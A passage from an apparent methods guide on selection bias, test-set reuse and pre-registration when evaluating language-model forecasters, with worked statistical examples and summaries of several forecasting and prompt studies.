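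The procedure has to include every choice that depends on scores. If the tester first picks the best prompt using all four quarters and then runs the five steps, the later quarters are no longer held out. The tester also has to drop forecasts in one block that settle in the next, as with a single split.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied searches for the training settings of conventional machine-learning models. It used outer test sets to check how often a search ended on settings that did worse on new data than settings it had already found. About 60% of the searches showed no such loss, so searching further often does no harm to the choice even when it inflates the score.

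### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu published a related method in 2017 for people who test many trading strategies on historical data. It estimates how often the winner on one half of the data ranks in the bottom half on the rest:

1. Record every cell's score in an even number of time blocks.
2. Take half of the blocks and find the cell with the highest average score there.
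3. Find that cell's rank in the other half of the blocks.
4. Repeat for every possible way of choosing half of the blocks.
5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median in the other half.

With eight blocks there are 70 splits, and with 16 there are 12,870. A small invented example with four quarters has only six:

| Model | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average |
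|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 61% | 60% | 61% | 61.0% |
| B | 70% | 58% | 55% | 57% | 60.0% |
| C | 56% | 59% | 65% | 59% | 59.8% |
| D | 58% | 60% | 59% | 60% | 59.3% |

B ranks first in every half that includes the first quarter, and last in the other half each time. C ranks first in the two remaining halves that include the third quarter, and also ranks last in the other half each time. A ranks first only when the tester chooses on the second and fourth quarters, and it then ranks second in the other half. So the chosen model finishes in the bottom half of the ranking in five of the six splits, a probability of 83%.

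A high value can occur even when the choice is harmless. If all the cells are equally good, choosing any of them loses no accuracy, but the winner's rank on the other half is random, so the method gives about 50% on average. In the example, the models' yearly averages are so close that a model well ahead in one half of the year is almost bound to be behind in the other, which pushes the figure above 50%.

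The winning score can be too high even when the winner rarely ranks in the bottom half of the held-out results. Suppose 100 cells have a true accuracy of 65% and 100 have 50%, with independent errors, 200 questions for choosing and another 200 held out. The winner almost always comes from the better group, so it ranks in the bottom half of the held-out results only about 1% of the time. But its score on the questions used for choosing averages 73 or 74%, more than eight points too high.

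Some of the method's splits also use later blocks for selection and earlier blocks for reporting. For language models, the results from those splits mix the effect of selection with leakage and the advantage of recent training data.

### How often the same questions can be reused

Held-out questions can be used for more than one search, but each new choice based on their scores makes them less independent of the result. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes how this can happen on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Competitors repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers then determine the final ranking on a separate, unused test set. According to the paper, comparing the leaderboard scores with the final scores often revealed significant overfitting.

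How the tester uses the scores matters as much as the number of tests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) considers an experimenter who designs all the models before testing any of them. Selection bias is then of little concern if the test set has at least ten thousand examples, as is typical in machine learning. For 200 equally accurate cells, the best score would be 1.3 points too high with 10,000 questions per cell and 13.5 points too high with 100.

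Inflation can grow much faster if the tester uses each score to design the next attempt. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a result that this inflation can grow in proportion to √(i/N), where i is the number of attempts and N is the number of test examples. If the tester designs all the models beforehand, the growth is closer to √(ln i / N).

Someone could answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, repeat this 101 times and learn the score of each set of answers. The best set would score about 62% on average. If they instead reversed every set that scored below 50%, so that all the sets were slightly better than chance on these questions, and then took a majority vote on each question, the vote would score about 79%. It would still score 50% on average on new questions.

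Few testers would do this deliberately, but a developer who keeps the prompt changes that raise the score and drops those that lower it is using the scores in a similar way.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) names two kinds of protection, adding noise to the answers and limiting feedback. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses noise. The tester submits a model, and a program compares the model's scores on the choosing set and the held-out set. If the two are close, the program returns the choosing-set score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out questions. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the held-out score with noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, the held-out set can no longer be used.

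The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published in the same year, limits leaderboard feedback. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than a certain margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best score. This defeats the coin-tossing attack because, for most sets, the attacker no longer learns whether the score was above or below 50%.

Both methods work better with large test sets. With 100 questions, a single score has a standard error of about five points, so a Ladder with a much smaller step would still report lucky gains as improvements. With a five-point step, a real improvement of three points would usually go unreported.

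In practice, reusing a test set has done less harm than the theory allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, a more reassuring result than the earlier Kaggle examples. Some of the same researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks and found that accuracy fell but the models ranked in much the same order. They attributed most of the fall to differences between the old and new images.

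Several features of these tests may explain the result, but only some apply to forecasting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to similarity among the models, which probably limits inflation among language models too. Image benchmarks also tend to have thousands of examples and many possible labels, both of which make overfitting harder. A forecasting test often has only 50 or 100 questions per cell, each with two possible answers.

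### Errors in choosing and errors in quoting

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much testers gain by ignoring the usual advice and choosing training settings on the test set. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, then compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set.

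The two rules picked the same model in nearly half of the runs on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, and in about one in nine on a small paraphrase-detection benchmark. Choosing on the test set raised the score by a statistically significant amount on every benchmark, but in 20 of the main analysis's 24 combinations of benchmark and model type, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking barely changed when every model went through the same kind of search, but when only some did, those models had an unfair advantage.

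Fregonara and colleagues conclude that choosing on the test set is often fairly harmless and that researchers should report it openly. This is reasonable for rankings, but the comparison with normal variation is less reassuring for a quoted score. Normal variation raises scores as often as it lowers them, while choosing on the test set never lowers the score in this design.

Forecasting data show a similar difference. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested ten ways of choosing among 50 conventional forecasting models on 3,111 series of numbers. For each series, they made the choice using the first 70% of the data, then measured how much larger the chosen model's error was on the last 30% than the best model's. The table shows typical results for four of the methods:

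| Method used for choosing | Picked the best model | Extra error, all series | Extra error, series under 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive blocks in time order | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Randomly shuffled cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Ten randomly placed test periods | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| One test period at the end | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

All four methods did better than a random guess, which would pick the best of 50 models 2% of the time, but they still missed the best model more than 90% of the time. The loss was usually small because many other models were nearly as good. It was several times larger for short series, and every method sometimes chose a model far worse than the best.

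Choosing models on a single test period, which Cerqueira and colleagues call "holdout", gave the worst choices. They used that period only for choosing and measured the result on the final 30% of the data. Their finding therefore supports choosing on several periods, while still reporting results on held-out questions.

A method can also be good at choosing a model even if it estimates accuracy poorly. Randomly shuffled cross-validation, which mixes past and future observations, was the worst method for estimating accuracy in an earlier study of 174 time series, but here it was nearly as good as the best methods at choosing a model.

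These results come from conventional models that forecast only one step ahead, with at least 500 observations per series. Someone testing language models with 50 questions per cell should expect larger losses from choosing badly. Even so, they can reasonably reuse old questions to choose a model, especially if those questions cover several periods, and save the few unused questions for measuring its accuracy.

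The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round of a benchmark. This suits forecasting because new events keep supplying new questions. A tester can choose a model from this quarter's results, report its accuracy on next quarter's questions, and then use both quarters' results to make the next choice. A new set of seven-day forecasts can settle within weeks, but a tester who chooses a model for its one-year forecasts has to wait more than a year for a live, held-out score.

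## Fixing the evaluation in advance

Held-out questions remove selection bias only if the tester makes every choice before scoring them. A tester who has already settled on one model could still score it on the held-out questions at five horizons, using both accuracy and the Brier score, and quote the most flattering of the ten figures. Pre-registration addresses this by having the tester post a dated, public evaluation and analysis plan before seeing any results. Readers can then count the planned comparisons and see whether the tester later switched to another horizon, test period or measure.

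Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapted pre-registration from psychology and medicine. They illustrate the need for it with forecasts of how often people will re-post a message on social media. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because few messages get that many. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

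The template has two parts. Before training any model, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the data, the measures and the baselines. Before opening the test data, the researcher records the final model, any earlier access to the test data and any changes to the first part. For a language model forecaster, the tester would complete the first part before trying out prompts and search tools, and the second before scoring the held-out questions.

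### Registered plans and live forecasts

A live evaluation keeps the outcomes from influencing the forecasts, but they can still influence the analysis if no plan was registered beforehand. A registered plan does not keep outcomes from influencing forecasts that are made after the events have occurred.

Several groups tested language models live on the 2026 football World Cup. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six models forecast all 104 matches before kickoff, and the researchers kept every run. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) collected predictions of the whole tournament before it began and awarded points for exact scores, match outcomes, group rankings and progress through the knockout rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the leaderboard depends on the weight given to each. Anyone who chose the weights after the final could favour a particular model, even though every forecast was made before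 the tournament.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal et al., 2026) fixed more of these choices in advance. Seven models forecast every match at three horizons, with and without web search and with two kinds of prompt, for a total of 84 combinations and 8,736 forecasts. The study designated the forecasts from 24 hours before kickoff as primary and corrected for multiple comparisons within predefined families of tests. None of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models was significant.

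The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so it runs from 0 to 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score 24 hours before kickoff, 0.506. Two hours before kickoff, with web search, it scored 0.497, against 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds. A developer who was free to choose which result to report could have advertised that the model beats the bookmakers, based on a difference of 0.001 over 104 matches.

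### A registered test of 37 prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether small changes to a prompt make language models better forecasters. They registered their procedure and analysis publicly on the Open Science Framework. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added or changed an instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered the same 100 ForecastBench questions with every prompt. All the questions settled in December 2024, after the models' stated training cut-offs, so the answers should not have been in the training data if those dates are accurate.

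With 37 prompts and four models, there are 148 possible comparisons with the control. The registered analysis reduced them to 37 by pooling the models. The researchers took each forecast's squared error and subtracted the control prompt's squared error on the same question with the same model. The primary analysis estimated the average difference for each prompt, allowing for variation between questions and between models, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A simpler registered secondary analysis treated all forecasts as independent.

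The table shows the six prompts with the clearest effects. Negative differences mean better forecasts than with the control prompt:

| Prompt | Primary difference | Corrected p | Secondary difference | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 | 0.128 | −0.019 | 0.022 |
| Start from the historical frequency | −0.011 | 0.253 | −0.016 | 0.036 |
| Identify a general principle first | −0.011 | 0.256 | −0.015 | 0.036 |
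| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 0.253 | −0.016 | 0.086 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | <0.001 | +0.025 | 0.036 |
| Propose several answers, then select one | +0.033 | <0.001 | +0.028 | 0.010 |

In the primary analysis, no prompt significantly improved the forecasts, and two made them significantly worse. The paper's table labels the primary p-values as uncorrected, and the paper gives higher corrected values, such as 0.774 for the first prompt. But that prompt's test statistic of −2.56 has an ordinary p-value of 0.010, which the Benjamini–Hochberg method raises to 0.128. The researchers therefore seem to have applied the correction twice, though correcting once gives the same two significant results. With no correction, four prompts would have looked better than the control and three worse.

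The secondary analysis is more favourable to most prompts by about 0.005, and three remain significantly better than the control after correction. The plan ranked the two analyses beforehand, so readers know which one the researchers had committed to. The paper's abstract mentions slight benefits from references to base rates, but only the secondary analysis supports that claim.

A second study used the same registered analysis to test 18 longer prompts. Some combined prompts that had looked promising in the first study, while others came from published research or automatic prompt generators. The study also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt significantly improved the forecasts in the primary analysis, and one made them worse. In the secondary analysis, six prompts looked better before correction, but none did afterwards.

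Prompts brought little or no gain in both studies, but the second is not an independent replication because it used the same 100 questions. Any luck that helped the promising prompts on those questions should also have helped their combinations, so the lack of improvement is more convincing. The second study did not retest the two harmful prompts. Small gains remain possible because, judging by the standard errors, a prompt in the first study needed a true improvement of about 0.02 to have an 80% chance of remaining significant after the correction.

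### Registered tests with too little data

A registered test can still be inconclusive. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, a language model reads notices from Australia's electricity market operator, and a conventional model uses them to forecast price spikes. The protocol split the 5% error rate equally between a 60-minute and a 24-hour horizon. The researchers added the 24-hour hypothesis after seeing a favourable result in their development data, which is legitimate because they tested it on separate data.

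The holdout contained 30,720 forecasts at each horizon but only five spikes, on three different days. At 24 hours, the notices improved the Brier score by 0.37%, with a 95% interval from −9.74% to +1.39%. A plan should therefore base its sample size on the number of independent events rather than the number of forecasts.

*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compared general-purpose time-series models, which are not language models, with two older methods of forecasting the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity. The registered plan included a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting. It was 2.99 percentage points for the 14 forecast dates in the holdout. Under the plan, any smaller observed difference counted as "not determined", whatever its p-value.

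All six comparisons got this label, although four had p-values below 0.05. The rule may have been too strict, since it assumed a standard error of about one point and the observed standard errors were between 0.07 and 0.46. But those estimates are also unreliable, because they come from only 14 overlapping forecasts. Nicolaysen kept to the rule and published the p-values next to the labels.

### A protocol for ten models at five horizons

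Suppose a company uses one of ten models and wants to know whether any of the other nine gives better forecasts 30 days ahead. It also wants to see how all ten do at 7, 14, 60 and 90 days. It could register this plan:

| Item | Rule | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Ten exact version identifiers, with the same prompt, settings and search tool | Unnoticed updates, and extra tuning for a favourite |
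| Question source | Yes-or-no questions from one named source, one per event, selected by a written rule at least 90 days ahead | Choosing questions that suit one model |
| Horizons | 30 days is primary; the other four are secondary | Quoting whichever horizon looks best |
| Test period | Events due to settle from 1 May to 31 October 2027 | Picking favourable months |
| Score | Average Brier score | Switching to a more flattering measure |
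| Missing forecasts | One retry within an hour, then a forecast of 0.5 | Gaining by refusing hard questions |
| Sample size | 600 events | Running a test too small to detect a useful difference |
| Stopping date | 30 November 2027, whatever the results so far | Stopping while a favourite is ahead |
| Comparison test | Nine question-by-question comparisons with the current model at 30 days, with Holm's correction | Choosing the test or adding comparisons afterwards |
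| Amendments | Dated additions that leave the original text in place | Rewriting the plan to fit the results |

A company that needs forecasts at every horizon could replace the primary horizon with a weighted average of accuracy across horizons, for example 40% for 30 days and 15% for each of the others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that the plan also define the family of comparisons that the correction covers.

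The sample size depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose each model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions and a correlation of 0.8 with the current model's. A single comparison then needs about 310 events to detect a true gap of 0.02 with 80% probability. Nine comparisons with a Bonferroni threshold need about 520, and giving all five horizons equal status would raise this to 45 comparisons and about 670 events. For the nine-comparison design, planning for 600 events leaves some room to annul questions that turn out to be ambiguous. Someone who can't see the forecasts should decide which ones to annul.

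If the test ignored missing forecasts, a model could improve its average by refusing close calls. In the prompt study, 38% of all refusals came from one prompt, which told models not to answer if they believed they couldn't forecast the question. Nicolaysen's plan drops a forecast date from a comparison if either model's forecast is missing, which works when missing forecasts are rare. If ten models each missed 3% of the questions at random, dropping every question that any model missed would discard 26% of the questions.

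The stopping date matters because every look at the results is another chance of a false positive. Someone who tests at the 5% significance level after each 20% of the questions, and stops at the first significant result, gets a false positive about 14% of the time.

Even with this plan, the best of the ten scores slightly overstates the chosen model's accuracy. If all ten models had the same true score, the best observed score would beat it by about 0.006 on average under the same assumptions. The plan should therefore say that the score quoted for the chosen model will come from new events after October.

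### When models change during the test

Providers retire and update models, sometimes in the middle of a study. Schröder and colleagues recorded the exact model version with every forecast, so a tester can spot a switch, but the tester also needs a rule for handling one. The protocol's rule for missing forecasts would give a retired model 0.5 on every remaining question. A better rule is to compare it with the current model only on events that both forecast before the retirement, and never to substitute its successor. Metaculus keeps its own 65 bots unchanged throughout a season, so they allow a cleaner comparison between models than the outside bots do.

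Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use the frequent release of new models as a safeguard against p-hacking. The researcher registers the analysis with a rule for which future models are eligible, then runs it on the first eligible model released. Because that model is not yet available at registration, the researcher cannot tune a prompt to it. For the models considered in the paper, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

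They tested the idea with tasks in which any positive finding would be false. In one, models used food diaries to judge on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, although there was no reason to expect a difference. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings and counted one as a successful manipulation if at least 53 of 100 answers favoured the second day. In 32 of 44 cases, or 73%, the manipulation failed on the next model. This is close to what chance alone would produce, because a combination with a true rate of 50% would fall short of 53 out of 100 about 69% of the time. In the part they had registered, which covered two tasks, six of seven manipulations failed on the new model.

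In forecasting, this approach is useful for testing claims about a method, such as whether a prompt or a search tool helps. A company choosing among existing models needs a different approach, because a result for the next model provides little evidence about the accuracy of the current ones. If the forecasts are live, researchers must also wait for the events to resolve after the next model is released.

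### Exploration and publishing the whole grid

Researchers can register a plan and still follow up surprises, as *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) argues in response to some researchers' worry that they can't. The researcher only has to say which analyses were planned. An interesting cell can then become the primary horizon of the next registered test, as the 24-hour horizon did in the electricity study.

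Testers often think of registering only after they have done the exploration. They can still publish every score instead of only the best one. For ten models at five horizons in one test period, that means a table of 50 scores, each with its number of questions and standard error. Testers should also list the prompts and tools they left out of the table, and release the individual forecasts so that others can apply the corrections for multiple comparisons. Schröder and colleagues released all their forecasts, including the failed requests.

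Reporting the whole grid makes a high score easier to interpret. If all 50 cells had a true accuracy of 60%, with 100 questions each and independent errors, the best would average about 71%. A reader would need to see all 50 scores to tell that a single 71% is unremarkable. Readers can also look up the horizon they need or calculate an average with their own weights. But reporting the grid doesn't make the top score any less inflated, and the grid leaves out any attempts the tester didn't record.

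### Unpublished plans and broken plans

Registration does not control the chance of a false positive across teams. If 20 teams each register one test of a useless method at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one finds a significant benefit is 64%. If only the successful teams publish, the literature will look convincing even though every team followed its plan. A public registry helps because readers can search it for similar plans and ask what became of them.

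This works only if the plans are visible. According to Hofman and colleagues, both OSF and AsPredicted, another registry, let researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it. A team could therefore register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. A benchmark organiser can prevent this by making every plan public on a fixed date and listing every entry, including those whose developers want to withdraw them.

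Researchers also depart from their plans. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their template on a practice problem, then asked what they would do if the test result were disappointing. Three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result if not fully reported.

The electricity study's protocol went through 44 amendments before the final version, many of them prompted by development results, but all made before the researchers opened the holdout. They stored the protocol only on their own computers, so there is no outside record of when they fixed it. They disclose all this. Nicolaysen avoided the dating problem with an independent timestamp.

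Changes made after seeing the outcomes need more caution, but some are necessary. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered forecasts of how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in use. After looking at the outcomes, the researchers found an error in the baseline they had registered. Correcting it made one of the main comparisons less favourable to their method, and they disclosed the change. A rule against all late corrections would have left a known error in the results. It is safer to keep both versions on record and state which one was made after the outcomes were known.

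Software can enforce part of a plan. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of registered studies of a language model, the analysis stops if any script differs from the registered version. The plan also states the number of tests in each family, so a missing test would be easy to notice. But a registration gives little protection unless someone compares the published results with the plan.
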